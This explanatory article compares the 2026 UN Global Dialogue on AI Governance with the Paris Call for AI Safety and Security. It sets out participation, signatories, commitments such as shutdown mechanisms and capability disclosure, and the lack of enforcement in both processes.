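Two international processes in 2026 made very different choices about whom to include and what to ask of them.

| | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could speak? | Governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts | About 50 leaders, executives, researchers and experts convened by President Macron |
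| Who decided? | UN member states created the forum, and two ambassadors chaired it | Governments and companies signed, and some civil society groups joined them |
| Who is bound? | Nobody | The signatories, by their own promises |

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the Geneva meeting drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Academics, companies, technical experts and civil society could submit views on the agenda, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. States still had privileges, because the organisers held closed consultations for governments alongside the public ones, as Pielemeier and colleagues report, and the programme included a high-level segment for governments.

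The meeting had so little power that it would be hard to say states or industry had captured it. The *EJIL: Talk!* article finds that governments did not share a starting point. The EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their statements in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights at all. Access to AI technology was the recurring theme. A UN panel of 40 independent experts also presented a report, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) relayed its warning that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities. The Dialogue could discuss that warning but had no means of making a developer act on it. Like the IGF, it hosts a broad discussion but does not make decisions. It meets next in New York in May 2027.

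The Paris Call has more specific commitments. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Any legal force would therefore have to come from states, and the declaration has no penalties.

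The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and only four civil society organisations as signatories. One of the four is LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The Dutch list from a day later has nine governments, nine companies and no civil society organisations, but the difference may be clerical, since the declaration was still open to endorsements. The four civil society signatories were mostly specialist AI safety and policy organisations, and could hardly represent everyone whom advanced AI might affect.

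Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. An internet standard can be useful to the networks that adopt it even if some others don't. But if Google or Meta releases a dangerous model, promises by OpenAI and Anthropic will not prevent the harm.
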